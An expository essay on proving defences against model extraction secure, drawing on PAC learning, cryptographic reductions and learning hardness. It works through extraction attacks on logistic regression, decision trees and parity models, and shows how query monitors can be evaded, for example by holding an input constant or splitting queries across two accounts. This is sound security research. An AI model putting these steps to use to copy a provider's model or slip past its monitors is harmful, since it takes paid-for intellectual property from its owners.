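# Proving a defence against model extraction secure by reduction from PAC learning

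## Model extraction, provable security and PAC learning

Model extraction means copying a machine learning model by sending it inputs and reading its outputs, with no other access to it. The model is a function that takes an input, such as a customer's record or an image, and returns a label or a score. Companies spend money training these models, keep them on their own servers, and charge customers for each query. A customer who copies the model can stop paying, and a spammer who copies a spam filter can test messages on the copy until one gets through. Providers have responded with many defences, which their designers justify mostly by experiment. For encryption, cryptographers can often prove that anyone who breaks a scheme quickly could also solve some problem that researchers have failed to solve for decades. The open question is whether a defence against model extraction can have the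 same kind of proof, based on a hard learning problem.

### Copying a model from its answers

Model extraction in its present form dates from *Stealing Machine Learning Models via Prediction APIs* by Tramèr, Zhang and colleagues (2016). They trained models in their own accounts on Amazon's and BigML's prediction services, as stand-ins for a victim's models, and then copied them.

Their simplest target was logistic regression, a linear classifier that nearly every such service offered. The model has one weight for each of its d input numbers, plus a constant β. It computes the weighted sum w·x + β and converts it into a confidence between 0 and 1 with the function σ(t) = 1/(1 + e^−t). The model assigns one label if the confidence is above one half and the other if it is below.

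Anyone can undo σ, because a confidence of p means that the weighted sum was ln(p/(1 − p)). Every answer from the service therefore gives a linear equation in the d + 1 unknown numbers, and d + 1 independent equations determine them all. For example, a lender's model might have two numerical inputs, income and debt. An attacker sends (0, 0) and reads a confidence of 0.269, which gives β = −1. The input (1, 0) returns 0.731, so the income weight plus β equals 1, and the income weight is 2. The input (0, 1) returns 0.119, so the debt weight plus β equals −2, and the debt weight is −1. The attacker has recovered the whole model with three queries, and would need no more if the lender had trained it on more loan records.

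Tramèr and colleagues tested the attack on six two-class data sets, two of which were synthetic. It needed 41 queries on average and 113 at most, and the copies agreed with the originals on every input they tested. At Google's prices then, an attack of this size would have cost less than ten cents. No sensible limit on the number of queries would stop it, since an honest customer with a small spreadsheet of inputs sends more.

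An obvious defence is to return only the label, without the confidence. This leaves the attacker no equations to solve. Tramèr and colleagues then needed up to 100 times as many queries for some kinds of model, but they still obtained copies that matched the original on more than 99% of the input space. The slowdown is slight for plain linear classifiers. In *Exploring Connections Between Active Learning and Model Extraction*, Chandrasekaran, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2019) extracted most of the linear classifiers they tried from labels alone, with about nine cents' worth of queries at Amazon's rates.

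Other providers use observational defences, which monitor clients' queries and cut off clients whose queries look like an attack. In *Covert Learning*, Canetti and Karchmer (2021) described the history of such monitoring as a cat-and-mouse sequence in which neither side had obtained any rigorous guarantee. *Model Privacy* (2025) made a similar criticism of attacks and defences in general, which often lacked both a theoretical foundation and common standards of evaluation. Experiments alone cannot rule out that a defence that has survived the known attacks will fail against a new one.

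### What a security proof establishes

Cryptographers faced the same difficulty with ciphers, and they resolved it by defining security as a game and proving a statement about every possible player. *Lecture 4* of an MIT course on cryptography and machine learning (Goldwasser, Moraitaki and Pulling, 2026) gives the version for encryption. An adversary, usually called Eve, chooses two messages. A challenger draws a secret key, tosses a fair coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and gives Eve the result. Eve wins if she correctly says which message was encrypted. Blind guessing wins half the time, so the scheme is secure if no adversary can do noticeably better. Eve knows every detail of the scheme except the key and the coin tosses, a convention that goes back to Auguste Kerckhoffs in the nineteenth century.

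The oldest scheme that meets this standard is the one-time pad. The two parties share a random string of bits, the pad, and the sender adds it to the message bit by bit, with 1 + 1 counting as 0. The message 00011 with the pad 10111 becomes 10100. Every possible message is equally compatible with 10100, since exactly one pad would turn each message into it. Eve therefore wins exactly half the time, however powerful her computer is. The pad must be as long as the message. Claude Shannon proved in 1949 that any scheme with this perfect secrecy needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages.

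Modern cryptography escapes Shannon's bound by requiring security only against adversaries who run in polynomial time. This means that, for some constant c, the number of steps they take grows no faster than n^c, where n measures the size of the problem (here, the length of the key). With n = 100, an algorithm that takes n³ steps needs a million of them, while one that takes 2^n steps needs about 10^30. The definition also lets Eve succeed with probability slightly above one half, provided the excess is negligible, meaning that as n grows it eventually falls below 1/n^c for every constant c. For example, 2^−n is negligible, but 1/n^100 is not. The threshold is this strict so that an attacker who、makes a polynomial number of tries, each with a negligible chance of success, still has only a negligible chance overall.

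A short key is enough against such an adversary. A pseudorandom generator is a fast, deterministic procedure G that stretches a random n-bit seed into a longer string that no polynomial-time test can distinguish from a truly random one with more than negligible advantage. The two parties share only the seed K, and the sender uses G(K) as the pad.

The proof that this is secure is a reduction, a procedure that turns any algorithm for one problem into an algorithm for another. Suppose some Eve wins the game with probability 1/2 + α, where α is not negligible. Her success makes it possible to build a test that defeats the generator:

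1. The test receives a string z, which is either an output of G on a random seed or truly random.
2. It obtains two messages from Eve, picks one by a coin toss, adds z to it as the pad and gives Eve the result.
3. If Eve names the right message, the test answers "pseudorandom"; otherwise it answers "random".

When z comes from the generator, Eve is attacking the scheme she is assumed to break, so the test outputs "pseudorandom" with probability 1/2 + α. When z is truly random, the encryption is a one-time pad and Eve has no information, so the test outputs "pseudorandom" with probability 1/2. The test therefore separates the two cases by a margin of α. This contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom generator, so no such Eve exists. The proof does not depend on how Eve works, so it also covers attacks that nobody has invented yet.

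It covers them only if pseudorandom generators exist, and no one has proved that they do. Such a proof would also show that P differs from NP, meaning that some problems have answers a computer can quickly check but not quickly find. If P equalled NP, a fast algorithm could decide whether any n-bit seed produces a given string of n + 1 bits, because a proposed seed is easy to check. The algorithm would accept every output of the generator and reject at least half of all random strings, since there are only half as many seeds as strings, and this would break the generator. A proof of security without any assumption would therefore also prove that P differs from NP. According to 新智元's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), that question was still open in November 2026, after a season in which AI systems had settled many other old problems.

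Goldwasser and colleagues point out that even a proof that P differs from NP would not be enough to prove a cipher secure. It would show that certain problems have some hard instances, but a cipher with a random key needs a problem whose random instances are hard, which cryptographers call average-case hardness. Protecting a model also requires average-case hardness, because the owner's model may be easy to copy even if some other model of the same type is hard to copy.

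### PAC learning

For model extraction, the natural place to look for a hard problem is the theory of learning, where the standard definition is PAC learning, short for "probably approximately correct". An unknown function f belongs to a known concept class, such as all linear classifiers or all decision trees up to a certain size. The learner receives random examples: inputs x drawn from some distribution D, each with its label f(x). It must output a function g that rarely disagrees with f on fresh inputs from the same distribution. Two parameters, both between 0 and 1, make this exact. With probability at least 1 − δ, the learner's output must satisfy

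Pr[g(x) ≠ f(x)] ≤ ε, for x drawn from D.

The error parameter ε corresponds to "approximately" and the confidence parameter δ to "probably". With ε = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the learner must produce a function that errs on at most one input in a hundred, in at least 95 runs out of 100. Some runs must be allowed to fail because a random sample can be unrepresentative. In the full definition, which Chandrasekaran and colleagues use, a single learner must succeed for every function in the class and every distribution D. Security proofs often fix D in advance, for instance as the uniform distribution over all inputs.

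This definition limits the number of examples the learner needs but not its computing time. *Efficient* PAC learning also requires the learner to run in time polynomial in the size of the input, 1/ε and 1/δ. This requirement is the most important part of the definition for security, because a shortage of examples gives almost no protection.

Suppose that 1,000 bits are enough to write down any function in the class, so the class has at most 2^1000 members. Call a member bad if its error exceeds ε. A bad function agrees with a random example with probability below 1 − ε, and with all of m independent examples with probability below (1 − ε)^m, which is at most e^(−εm). The chance that any bad function agrees with all m examples is therefore at most 2^1000 · e^(−εm). This bound falls to δ when m reaches (1000 · ln 2 + ln(1/δ))/ε. For ε = δ = 0.01, that is about 70,000 examples. With probability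 at least 99%, any function in the class that fits them all has error of at most 1% and can serve as a copy. For fixed ε and δ, the number of examples needed grows only linearly with the description length. A provider that answers queries in bulk therefore has to expect to give away enough data to determine a close copy of its model.

The calculation leaves out how the learner finds a function that fits the examples. No computer can go through 2^1000 candidates. Some classes have a shortcut, such as solving linear equations, but for others nobody knows one. Only the computing time needed for this search can protect a model that answers many queries. That protection is conditional, like the security of the short pad. Checking whether a candidate fits the examples is easy, so if P equalled NP there would be a fast way to find one that fits, and no class of quickly computable functions with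 short descriptions would be hard to learn.

### Random examples and chosen queries

A PAC learner has to use the examples it is given, whereas a customer of a prediction service can choose what to ask. Learning theorists call such a request a membership query. Tramèr and colleagues already noted that an attacker on a service that returns only labels is in exactly the position of a learner with membership queries.

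A threshold on a line shows how much a learner gains by choosing its own inputs. The inputs are uniformly distributed between 0 and 1, and the model answers 0 below some secret point t and 1 from t upwards. Suppose the permitted error is ε = 0.001. A learner with random examples can output the smallest input labelled 1. Its guess is off by more than 0.001 only if no example fell in the stretch of length 0.001 just above t. With 1/ε = 1,000 examples, that happens about 37% of the time, and reducing the risk to 1% takes about 4,600 examples. An attacker with membership queries can instead query 0.5, learn which half contains t, query the middle of that half, and repeat. Ten queries always narrow t down to an interval of length 1/1024, which is shorter than 0.001. In general, a learner needs about 1/ε random examples but only about log₂(1/ε) membership queries.

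In the threshold example, choosing the inputs reduces the number of queries, but both learners finish instantly. In *Lecture 19* of the same MIT course, Vaikuntanathan, Ozer and Yun (2026) work through a case where choosing the inputs saves computing time, which is much more serious for a defender. The model holds a secret string s of n bits. Given an input string a, it computes whether the number of 1s in a, counting only the positions where s has a 1, is odd or even. It outputs the wrong answer with some small probability p. A number of random examples proportional to n is enough to identify s, because every wrong candidate disagrees with about half of the answers while s disagrees with only a few. But trying all the candidates takes 2^n steps, and the fastest known method, which Avrim Blum, Adam Kalai and Hal Wasserman published in 2003, still takes about 2^(n/log n) steps and about as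 many examples.

The problem becomes easy if the attacker can choose the queries. To find the i-th bit of s, the attacker queries a random input, flips the input's i-th bit and queries again. Without noise, the two answers differ exactly when that bit of s is 1. If p is 0.05, both answers are noise-free at least 90% of the time, so a majority vote over a number of such pairs proportional to log n gives the right bit with high probability. Repeating this for each position recovers the whole secret in polynomial time, with roughly n log n queries.

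Decision trees, which commercial services do sell, appear to behave in the same way as noisy arithmetic. Canetti and Karchmer report that researchers believe trees of polynomial size are hard to learn from random examples, but that an algorithm Eyal Kushilevitz and Yishay Mansour published in 1993 learns them efficiently from membership queries. An owner who put such a tree behind an open interface could not cite the hardness of PAC learning as a guarantee, because it applies to attackers who see only random examples, and an open interface lets attackers choose their queries.

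Some functions resist extraction even when the attacker chooses the queries. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues mention neural networks that compute a pseudorandom function, whose answers look random to any efficient observer, so their owners need no defence against efficient extraction. Most models that anyone would pay for have more structure than that, and for them the defence has to remove the advantage that chosen queries give over random examples. If it could ensure that an attacker learns nothing from the interface beyond what random examples would supply, then any successful efficient extractor would be an efficient PAC learner, and for a class that has no such learner, the security proof would follow the same pattern as the proof for the short pad. The question is whether, for such a class, a defence can limit an attacker to what a PAC learner could do while still giving useful answers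 to honest clients, who also choose their own inputs.

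## Stating the security claim

To prove that a defence limits an attacker to what a PAC learner could do, one must first define what the attacker may do and what counts as a copy. Researchers have not agreed on either definition. In March 2026, Columbia University's *COMS E6261* (2026), a graduate seminar on cryptography and AI, held a session on model stealing with the discussion question "How should one define security of a successful defense?" A definition can follow the pattern of the game that cryptographers use for encryption.

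### The extraction game

Chandrasekaran and colleagues wrote such a game for model extraction. An owner holds a secret model f from a concept class F. The class is public, and so are an error function Err, which measures how far a copy is from f, and a threshold ε. The game has three steps:

1. The attacker receives a description of F.
2. It sends up to q inputs, one at a time, and receives f(x) for each input x. It may use earlier answers to choose later inputs.
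3. It outputs a function g, and wins if Err(g) is at most ε.

An attacker that wins with probability at least γ against every f in F carries out an "ε-extraction attack of complexity q and confidence γ". For example, recovering a linear regression model with d inputs by solving linear equations is a 0-extraction attack of complexity d + 1 and confidence 1.

Learning theorists call this attacker an active learner, because it chooses which inputs to have labelled. Some active learners can choose only inputs drawn from the distribution D. In *query synthesis*, the learner can make up any input, even one that would never occur in practice. Chandrasekaran and colleagues model extraction as query synthesis, since nothing restricts what an attacker sends and the attacker may know nothing about D. Every query-synthesis learner is then an extraction attack, because the attacker can run the learner,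 forward its queries to the service and output whatever the learner outputs. If the learner reaches error ε with probability 1 − δ after q queries, the attack has complexity q and confidence 1 − δ. The algorithms developed over decades for learning from membership queries can therefore be used as attacks on any service that answers every query.

The definition measures an attack only by its number of queries, because services charge per query. For a security proof, the game must also limit the attacker's running time, since an attacker with unlimited time could search the whole class for a function that fits the answers.

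### Drawing the model at random

An extraction attack in this sense must work against every model in the class. Ruling out such attacks would not give an owner the average-case hardness they need, because an attack that could copy 999,999 of the million models in a class would still not meet the definition.

A security claim therefore has a challenger draw f at random from a stated distribution over F, just as the challenger in the encryption game draws a key. The attacker knows the distribution but not the outcome. The claim is that, for every attacker within the stated limits,

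Pr[the attacker wins against f] ≤ β,

where the probability covers the draw of f and all the random choices that the attacker and the defence make. Real owners train their models on data and do not draw them from a list, so the distribution is an idealisation of training. The proof protects a real model only to the extent that training produces models as unpredictable as the draw.

Some published hardness results have a different form. *Efficient Active Auditing of Multi-Group Fairness with Bias Probes* (2026) proposes a way for auditors to check a model's fairness through queries, and states that recovering the model from the result is NP-hard. The proof is a reduction from Minimum Test Cover, the problem of deciding whether some K tests from a given list are enough to tell every pair of items apart. The items become candidate models and the tests become permitted queries, so the hard problem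 is deciding whether B queries can tell all the candidates apart.

This result does not bound β. NP-hardness concerns the worst-case lists of candidates and queries, while the owner needs a statement about a random model. The result also shows only that the smallest set of queries is hard to find. An attacker willing to send more can ask every query on the list and discard each candidate that disagrees with an answer. This takes time polynomial in the length of the two lists and leaves only candidates that match the owner's model on every permitted query.

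### What the attacker knows and sees

Attackers differ in how much they know about the data behind a model. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (2026), a survey, separates data-based extraction from data-free extraction. In data-based extraction, the attacker queries the model with some of the training data or a similar data set. In data-free extraction, the attacker starts with no data and refines artificial queries according to the model's answers. A defence that stops data-free attackers may fail against a competitor with its own customer records. The cautious choice is to assume that the attacker can draw inputs from D, and to state how many labelled examples it already holds.

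The claim must also specify everything the service returns. Chandrasekaran and colleagues define their game for services that return only a label, and only for complete inputs. In a 2019 survey of commercial interfaces, they found that Google and Microsoft also told clients which leaf of a decision tree an input had reached. Tramèr and colleagues had already used leaf identifiers, together with answers to incomplete inputs, to trace the paths of a tree one by one. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues point out that the interface to a model that outputs text may also reveal the probability of each possible next token. A proof for labels does not carry over to an interface that returns any of this extra information. Defences that add noise to the answers also need their own analysis, because they change the second step of the game.

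A query limit does little to stop an attacker who can open a new account after reaching it. The query count in the claim should therefore include all the accounts that one attacker controls, and the claim should state whether the defence examines accounts separately or together.

### What counts as a copy

*BarkBeetle* (2025), which presents an attack on decision trees, lists three goals for an attacker. *Functionally equivalent* extraction produces a copy whose output is the same, or nearly the same, on every input. *Fidelity* extraction produces a close replica of the target. *Task accuracy* extraction produces a model at least as accurate as the target on the underlying task, so the two may make different mistakes. An attacker could also try to recover the model's exact parameters, but this is often unnecessary because different parameters can give the same function. For example, two trees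 can test the same conditions in a different order and always give the same output.

A defence gives the strongest guarantee when it prevents the attacker's easiest goal, which is a copy with low error on D. An attacker with the exact parameters can compute the model's answer to every input, and a copy that gives the same answer to every input has zero error on D. A defence that prevents copies with low error on D therefore also prevents the more exact kinds of extraction. A defence that only hides the parameters may still let the attacker obtain a perfect working copy.

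Whether a copy counts as accurate can depend on the choice of D. *Model Extraction Warning in MLaaS Paradigm* (Kesarwani, Mukhoty and colleagues, 2017) measured each copy twice, once on the owner's test data and once on inputs spread uniformly over the input space. Suppose a loan model accepts incomes from 0 to £2 million, but 99% of applicants earn less than £200,000. A copy that is wrong on every income below £200,000 and right on all others has an error of 10% on uniform inputs and 99% on applicants, and an owner who sells loan decisions cares about the error on applicants.

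The threshold ε must also be lower than the error of a trivial guess. If a fraud detector flags 1% of payments, a function that never flags anything disagrees with it 1% of the time. With ε = 0.01, an attacker could win by submitting that function without sending a query.

Vaikuntanathan and colleagues say an attacker steals a model only if it reaches an error comparable to the original's with far fewer queries than the number of examples needed to train such a model from scratch. This excludes attackers who use the model only as a supply of labels. It also excludes an attacker who uses as many queries as training would take examples but far less computing time, even though an owner who relies on a computational assumption has to worry about that attacker.

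### Completeness and soundness

In the game so far, the service answers every query. An observational defence adds a monitor, an algorithm that examines a client's queries as they arrive and decides whether to keep answering. Karchmer (2022), in *The Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction*, treated such monitors as one abstract object and named two properties they need. A defence is *complete* if honest clients can use the model freely, and *sound* if it catches adversarial clients and prevents them from reverse engineering the model. The paper appeared in 2023 under a longer title, *Theoretical Limits of Provable Security Against Model Extraction by Efficient Observational Defenses*.

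A designer can quantify these properties by extending the extraction game. An honest client draws m inputs independently from D. The defence has completeness error α if such a client receives all m answers with probability at least 1 − α. It has soundness error β if every attacker within the stated limits wins the extraction game with probability at most β. The attacker wins whenever it outputs a good copy, even if the monitor has already closed its account, because closing the account does not remove the copy.

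Each property is easy to achieve without the other. A monitor that refuses everyone is perfectly sound but leaves the owner with no business, while one that serves everyone is perfectly complete but gives no protection. A monitor can also ignore the queries and admit each new client on the toss of a fair coin. It then refuses honest clients half the time, and an attacker who would always succeed if admitted succeeds half the time, so α = β = 1/2. With a biased coin the two errors still add up to 1, so a claim is interesting only if α + β is well below 1.

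The completeness condition also has to define who counts as honest. A lender might send the same application several times with different incomes, to tell the applicant what would change the decision. Those inputs are not independent draws from D, so the guarantee above does not cover that lender. A broader definition of honesty would cover it, but would also require the monitor to answer some of the queries that attackers use. *Model Privacy* treats this conflict as a trade-off to measure, with scores for the strength of attacks and defences and for the loss of usefulness that a defence causes.

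### Two early monitors

Kesarwani and colleagues designed an early observational defence for decision trees and tested it on BigML's prediction service. Their monitor collects each client's queries and answers and trains its own decision tree on them, as an attacker would. To estimate how much that tree has learned, the monitor sorts a labelled validation set from the owner into the tree's leaves and computes the information gain, which is the resulting reduction in uncertainty about the labels. It divides this by the information gain of the owner's tree and warns the owner when the ratio exceeds a chosen threshold.

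Suppose half of the applicants in the validation set have the label "approve", and the owner's tree sorts them perfectly. The gain is 1 bit. A client's tree sorts the applicants into two equal leaves, each with 90% of one label and 10% of the other. The remaining uncertainty is 0.47 bits, so the gain is 0.53 bits and the monitor's score is 53%. The client's copy is right 90% of the time, but an owner who read the score as an accuracy and set the threshold at 80% would get no warning.

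A second version of the monitor uses less memory. For each leaf of the owner's tree, it stores only the smallest and largest value the client has sent for each numerical input. These ranges form a box. To estimate what the client knows, the monitor compares the volume of the boxes with the volume that the owner's tree assigns to each class. The volume of a box is the product of the widths of its ranges, so if a client sends the same value for one input in every query, every volume is zero. An attacker could therefore copy the whole tree with a score of zero by holding constant an input that the tree never tests.

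Both versions can also combine the records of several clients to look for groups that might be colluding. Checking every group of k clients takes too long when there are many clients, so the monitor builds one group by repeatedly adding the client whose queries raise the score most.

PRADA (Juuti et al., 2019) examines the distances between a client's queries. According to *D-ADD* (2025), it computes a Shapiro–Wilk score, which measures how closely those distances follow a normal distribution. Some attackers start from a few real images and create many artificial variants of them. PRADA detects these attacks well because the mixture produces an unusual pattern of distances. But its design assumes that every attacker mixes inputs from clearly different sources, which is not true of an attacker who sends only ordinary images of one kind.

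Neither design has a soundness guarantee. Kesarwani and colleagues tested their monitor against two attacks, random queries and the path-tracing attack of Tramèr and colleagues. Their score also reflects what one learning algorithm can learn from the queries, and a better algorithm might learn more from the same queries.

### What honest clients reveal

Any complete defence must leak some information about the model. An attacker can draw m inputs from D and submit them, exactly as an honest client would. The queries have the same distribution in both cases, so the monitor must answer the attacker with the same probability, at least 1 − α. When it does, the attacker gets m random examples labelled by the model.

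Suppose that some efficient PAC learner needs at most m random examples from D to reach error ε, and fails with probability at most δ. The attacker runs it on the answers. The attack can fail only if the monitor cuts the attacker off or the learner fails, so it succeeds with probability at least 1 − α − δ. Hence β ≥ 1 − α − δ, or

α + β ≥ 1 − δ.

With α = 0.01 and δ = 0.05, the attacker succeeds at least 94% of the time. For small δ, the bound is close to what a monitor achieves by tossing coins. If an efficient algorithm can learn the class from the number of examples that honest clients receive, then no monitor can do much better than tossing coins.

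The owner could avoid this by setting m below the number of examples the learner needs, but only by turning away customers who send inputs in bulk. For the same reason, "the attacker learns nothing" is never the right security claim. Canetti and Karchmer accept a similar limit for someone who eavesdrops on another person's queries. Because the eavesdropper sees the answers, they require only that it learn no more than it would from random examples. A complete defence can at best hold attackers to the same level. For a class that is hard on average to learn from random examples, Karchmer uses a reduction to derive provable security from completeness and soundness.

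### A complete claim for a decision tree service

For example, suppose a service takes as input a form with 1,000 yes/no questions. The owner draws the model by picking 20 questions at random and splitting them into a group of 9 and a group of 11. The model outputs 1 if exactly one of two conditions holds: most answers in the group of 9 are "yes", or the number of "yes" answers in the group of 11 is odd. A decision tree with 2^20 leaves, or about a million, can compute this by checking the 20 answers in turn.

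Without a monitor, the model is easy to copy. An attacker fills in a form at random and sends it, then sends it 1,000 more times with a different answer changed each time. Changing an answer in the group of 11 always changes the output. Changing one in the group of 9 changes the output only when the other eight answers are tied, which happens 27% of the time, and changing any other answer has no effect. After repeating this with 30 random forms, a total of 30,030 queries, the attacker has a probability above 99.9% of having found all 20 questions and their groups, which gives it an exact copy.

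Random forms reveal much less. The output is statistically independent of the answers to any 11 questions, so a learner that searches for correlations must examine groups of at least 12. There are about 2 × 10^27 such groups. A faster method may exist, so this count does not prove hardness.

The claim for this service could read as follows. The owner publishes the procedure for drawing the model and the monitor's code, but keeps the model and the monitor's random choices secret. The service returns only the label. An honest client sends 100,000 forms, each filled in uniformly at random. An attacker has one account, sends at most 100,000 queries, runs for at most 10^12 steps and starts with no labelled forms.

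1. *Completeness:* an honest client receives all 100,000 answers with probability at least 99%.
2. *Soundness:* no attacker has more than a 1% chance of producing a function that disagrees with the model on at most 5% of uniformly random forms.

The claim must be restricted to one account if the monitor examines accounts separately. Suppose an attacker has two accounts. The first sends 30,000 fresh random forms. The second sends the same forms with one answer changed in each, changing the answer to each question 30 times. A random form with one answer changed is still random, so each account on its own behaves exactly like an honest client. By completeness, the monitor serves both with probability at least 98%, and the attacker compares the paired answers to recover the model.

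The condition on labelled forms matters for the same reason. An attacker who already had 30,000 random labelled forms that the monitor had never seen would need only the second account. Canetti and Karchmer use this method to hide a learner's queries when the model depends on few of its inputs and the learner has private random examples. Their method needs no hardness assumption, so it works even against a monitor with unlimited computing power.

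These numbers describe a single service, but proofs by reduction usually concern a family of services of growing size. For n questions, the owner would pick about 2 log₂ n of them, so the tree would have about n² leaves. The limits on queries and running time become polynomials in n, and the 1% in the soundness condition becomes a negligible function of n. Karchmer's main theorem is a serious obstacle to the claim in this form, because it rules out an efficient monitor with both properties for polynomial-size decision trees if the noisy parity problem, called Learning Parity with Noise, is hard enough.

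## Choosing a class of models that is hard to learn

A monitor can make a difference only if the owner draws the model from a concept class that is hard to learn from random examples but easy to learn with membership queries. If the class is easy to learn from random examples, a monitor cannot protect the model. If the class is hard to learn even for an attacker who chooses every query, the model does not need a monitor.

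| From random examples | With membership queries | Example | Consequence for the owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | Easy | Linear classifiers | Honest use already gives away a copy, so no monitor helps |
| Hard | Hard | Pseudorandom functions | The model needs no monitor |
| Hard | Easy | Small decision trees with uniform inputs | A monitor could stop extraction |

"Hard" means that no polynomial-time algorithm can learn the class, given some unproved assumption. Each row also applies to a particular distribution of inputs, so changing the distribution can move a class to another row.

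### Linear classifiers

Every labelled example from a linear classifier gives a linear inequality in its weights, because the weighted sum of the inputs is above a threshold for one label and below it for the other. Linear programming finds weights that satisfy all the inequalities in polynomial time, and weights that fit enough random examples closely copy the classifier. An attacker can therefore copy the classifier while behaving exactly like an honest client, so the completeness and soundness errors of any monitor must add up to nearly 1.

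An attacker who can choose the queries needs fewer of them. For linear classifiers with d inputs and error ε, Chandrasekaran and colleagues give a bound proportional to d·log(1/ε), while random examples take roughly d/ε. With 20 inputs and an error of 1%, that is about 130 queries instead of 2,000.

### Pseudorandom functions

*How to Construct Random Functions* (Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali, 1986) opens with a remark by Alan Turing about a small program on a Manchester computer. The program took a sixteen-figure number and returned another, and Turing defied anyone to predict its outputs for untried numbers from the outputs already seen. The paper exactly defines functions that are unpredictable in this way and shows how to build them.

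A pseudorandom function is a family of functions F_s, one for each secret key s of n bits. Anyone who holds s can compute F_s(x) quickly. An attacker without s may query the function on any inputs and use earlier answers to choose later inputs. No polynomial-time attacker can distinguish F_s, for a random key s, from a truly random function with more than negligible advantage. The value of a truly random function at each new input is an independent coin toss, so earlier answers carry no information about it.

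The construction starts from a pseudorandom generator G that stretches n bits to 2n. To compute F_s(011), the owner applies G to s and keeps the left half of the output, because the first bit is 0. The owner then applies G to that half and keeps the right half, because the second bit is 1, and repeats this step for the third bit, which is also 1. The first bit of the result can serve as the label. Computing F_s on a k-bit input takes k applications of G, although there are 2^k such inputs.

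Bogdanov and Rosen, in *Pseudorandom Functions*, a survey, prove that no efficient attacker can copy such a function. Suppose an attacker sends q queries and outputs a function g that matches F_s on a uniformly random input with probability 1/2 + ε. The attacker then supplies a test that tells whether a black box contains F_s or a random function:

1. Run the attacker, passing its queries to the box and the answers back.
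2. When the attacker outputs g, draw a new random input x and ask the box for its answer.
3. Answer "pseudorandom" if g(x) matches the box, and "random" otherwise.

If the box contains F_s, the test answers "pseudorandom" with probability 1/2 + ε. If it contains a random function, the function's value at x is a fresh coin toss unless the attacker had already queried x, which happens with probability at most q/2^k. In that case the test answers "pseudorandom" with probability at most 1/2 + q/2^k, so it separates the two cases by at least ε − q/2^k. With 128-bit inputs and 2^40 queries (about a trillion), q/2^k is 2^−88. Even a copy that is right 51% of the time would therefore let the test distinguish F_s from a random function, which contradicts the definition of a pseudorandom function.

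The soundness condition concerns an attacker that may rarely win, but whose copy is good when it does, say with an error of at most 5%. The test can compare the attacker's copy g with the box on 1,000 fresh inputs and answer "pseudorandom" only if at least 900 match. A winning copy almost always passes. If the box holds a random function, passing would require g to predict at least 900 of 1,000 coin tosses. The attacker's chance of winning is therefore negligible, even with no monitor.

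Few owners sell models that resemble a pseudorandom function. A spam filter usually gives similar messages the same label, whereas changing one bit of a pseudorandom function's input changes the label about half the time. An owner could build F_s into a useful model, for example by letting it decide the 10% of cases where the decision matters least. But the secret key would protect only those cases, so an attacker who copied the rest of the model and guessed on that 10% would have an error of only 5%.

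### Cryptographic hardness for simpler classes

One-way functions are easy to compute but hard to invert on random inputs. If they exist, circuits of polynomial size can compute pseudorandom functions, so the class of all such circuits is hard to learn even with queries. This class includes everything a fast program can compute. Owners sell more restricted models, so they need to know how simple a class can be and still be hard to learn.

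Kearns and Valiant (1994), in *Cryptographic Limitations on Learning Boolean Formulae and Finite Automata*, answered this for random examples by treating an eavesdropper as a learner. In a small example of RSA encryption, a sender encrypts a number x as the remainder when x³ is divided by N = 33. So 2 becomes 8, and 7 becomes 13, because 7³ = 343 = 10 × 33 + 13. The receiver knows that 33 = 3 × 11 and can use these factors to work out that raising the encrypted number to the seventh power and taking the remainder reverses the encryption. For example, 8⁷ leaves a remainder of 2. When N is large, nobody knows an efficient way to find the right power without the factors.

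An eavesdropper can still encrypt numbers of its own. Each encryption gives a labelled example of the decryption function, such as input 8 with answer 2, or input 13 with answer 7. If a class containing the decryption function had an efficient learner, the eavesdropper could train it on these examples and read other people's messages.

Kearns and Valiant simplified the decryption step until three modest classes could carry it out: Boolean formulas, finite automata (machines that read an input one symbol at a time with a fixed set of internal states) and constant-depth threshold circuits, which they describe as simplified neural networks. An efficient learner for any of these classes could be used to invert RSA, factor Blum integers (products of two primes that each leave remainder 3 on division by 4) and recognise which numbers are squares modulo a composite number. This holds even if the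 learner predicts only slightly better than guessing.

Their theorems apply whatever form the learner's output takes. Security requires this because an attacker wants a working copy and does not mind how it is written. Some older results rule out only outputs of a particular form, so they give the owner no protection. For example, it is NP-hard to find, from examples, a good formula that joins two AND-clauses with an OR, but a polynomial-time algorithm can learn the same functions if it may write its answer in a different form.

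The eavesdropper cannot ask for decryptions, so this argument does not cover membership queries. Finite automata show that the gap is real, because an earlier algorithm of Dana Angluin's learns them efficiently with queries. Angluin and Kharitonov (1991), in *When Won't Membership Queries Help?*, extended the argument by using stronger encryption. They took a public-key scheme that stays secure even when an attacker can have any strings decrypted before receiving the ciphertext it must read. They then treated the decryption function as the model, with label 1 for every string that decrypts to 1. An extractor for this model gives an attack on the scheme:

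1. When the extractor sends a query, the attacker has that string decrypted and returns the result.
2. When the extractor needs a random example, the attacker encrypts a random bit with the public key and returns the ciphertext, labelled with that bit.
3. When the extractor has finished, the attacker uses its copy to decrypt the challenge ciphertext.

A copy with an error of at most 1/4 decrypts the challenge correctly at least 3/4 of the time, while a secure scheme allows a success rate only negligibly above 1/2. Angluin and Kharitonov conclude that if any one of Kearns and Valiant's three number problems is hard, Boolean formulas and constant-depth threshold circuits are hard to learn even with queries. Queries make formulas easy to learn if each variable appears once, but formulas in which variables may appear three times are as hard to learn as formulas in general.

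The inputs in this proof are encryptions of random bits. An owner whose clients send other inputs would need a different argument. For example, the known results on learning DNF formulas (ORs of AND-clauses) with queries depend on the input distribution. Angluin and Kharitonov consider models that output 0 unless the input carries a valid digital signature. An attacker who cannot forge signatures learns nothing from queries except the labels of examples it has already seen. Using this idea, and assuming a strong form of one-way function, they show that queries do not help with DNF formulas when the learner must handle every distribution. For uniform inputs, however, Bogdanov and Rosen cite an algorithm by Jeffrey Jackson that uses queries to learn polynomial-size DNF formulas efficiently.

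The signature argument also suggests a defence, in which a lender answers queries only about records signed by a credit bureau, so that attackers cannot make up inputs. Refusing malformed inputs can sometimes be enough. Angluin and Kharitonov point out that finite automata are learnable when the attacker may query any string, but become hard to learn when queries must come from a restricted set. Their construction uses strings that repeat one record many times. An automaton that reads the record many times can compute much more than one that reads it once, and the query algorithm succeeds only by sending strings that break the pattern. This defence does not help an owner whose honest clients can send any input.

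### Decision trees with uniform inputs

A decision tree tests one input bit at each node, branches on the result and outputs the label at the leaf it reaches. Its size is its number of leaves. The Kushilevitz–Mansour algorithm learns a small tree from membership queries by comparing the tree with parity functions.

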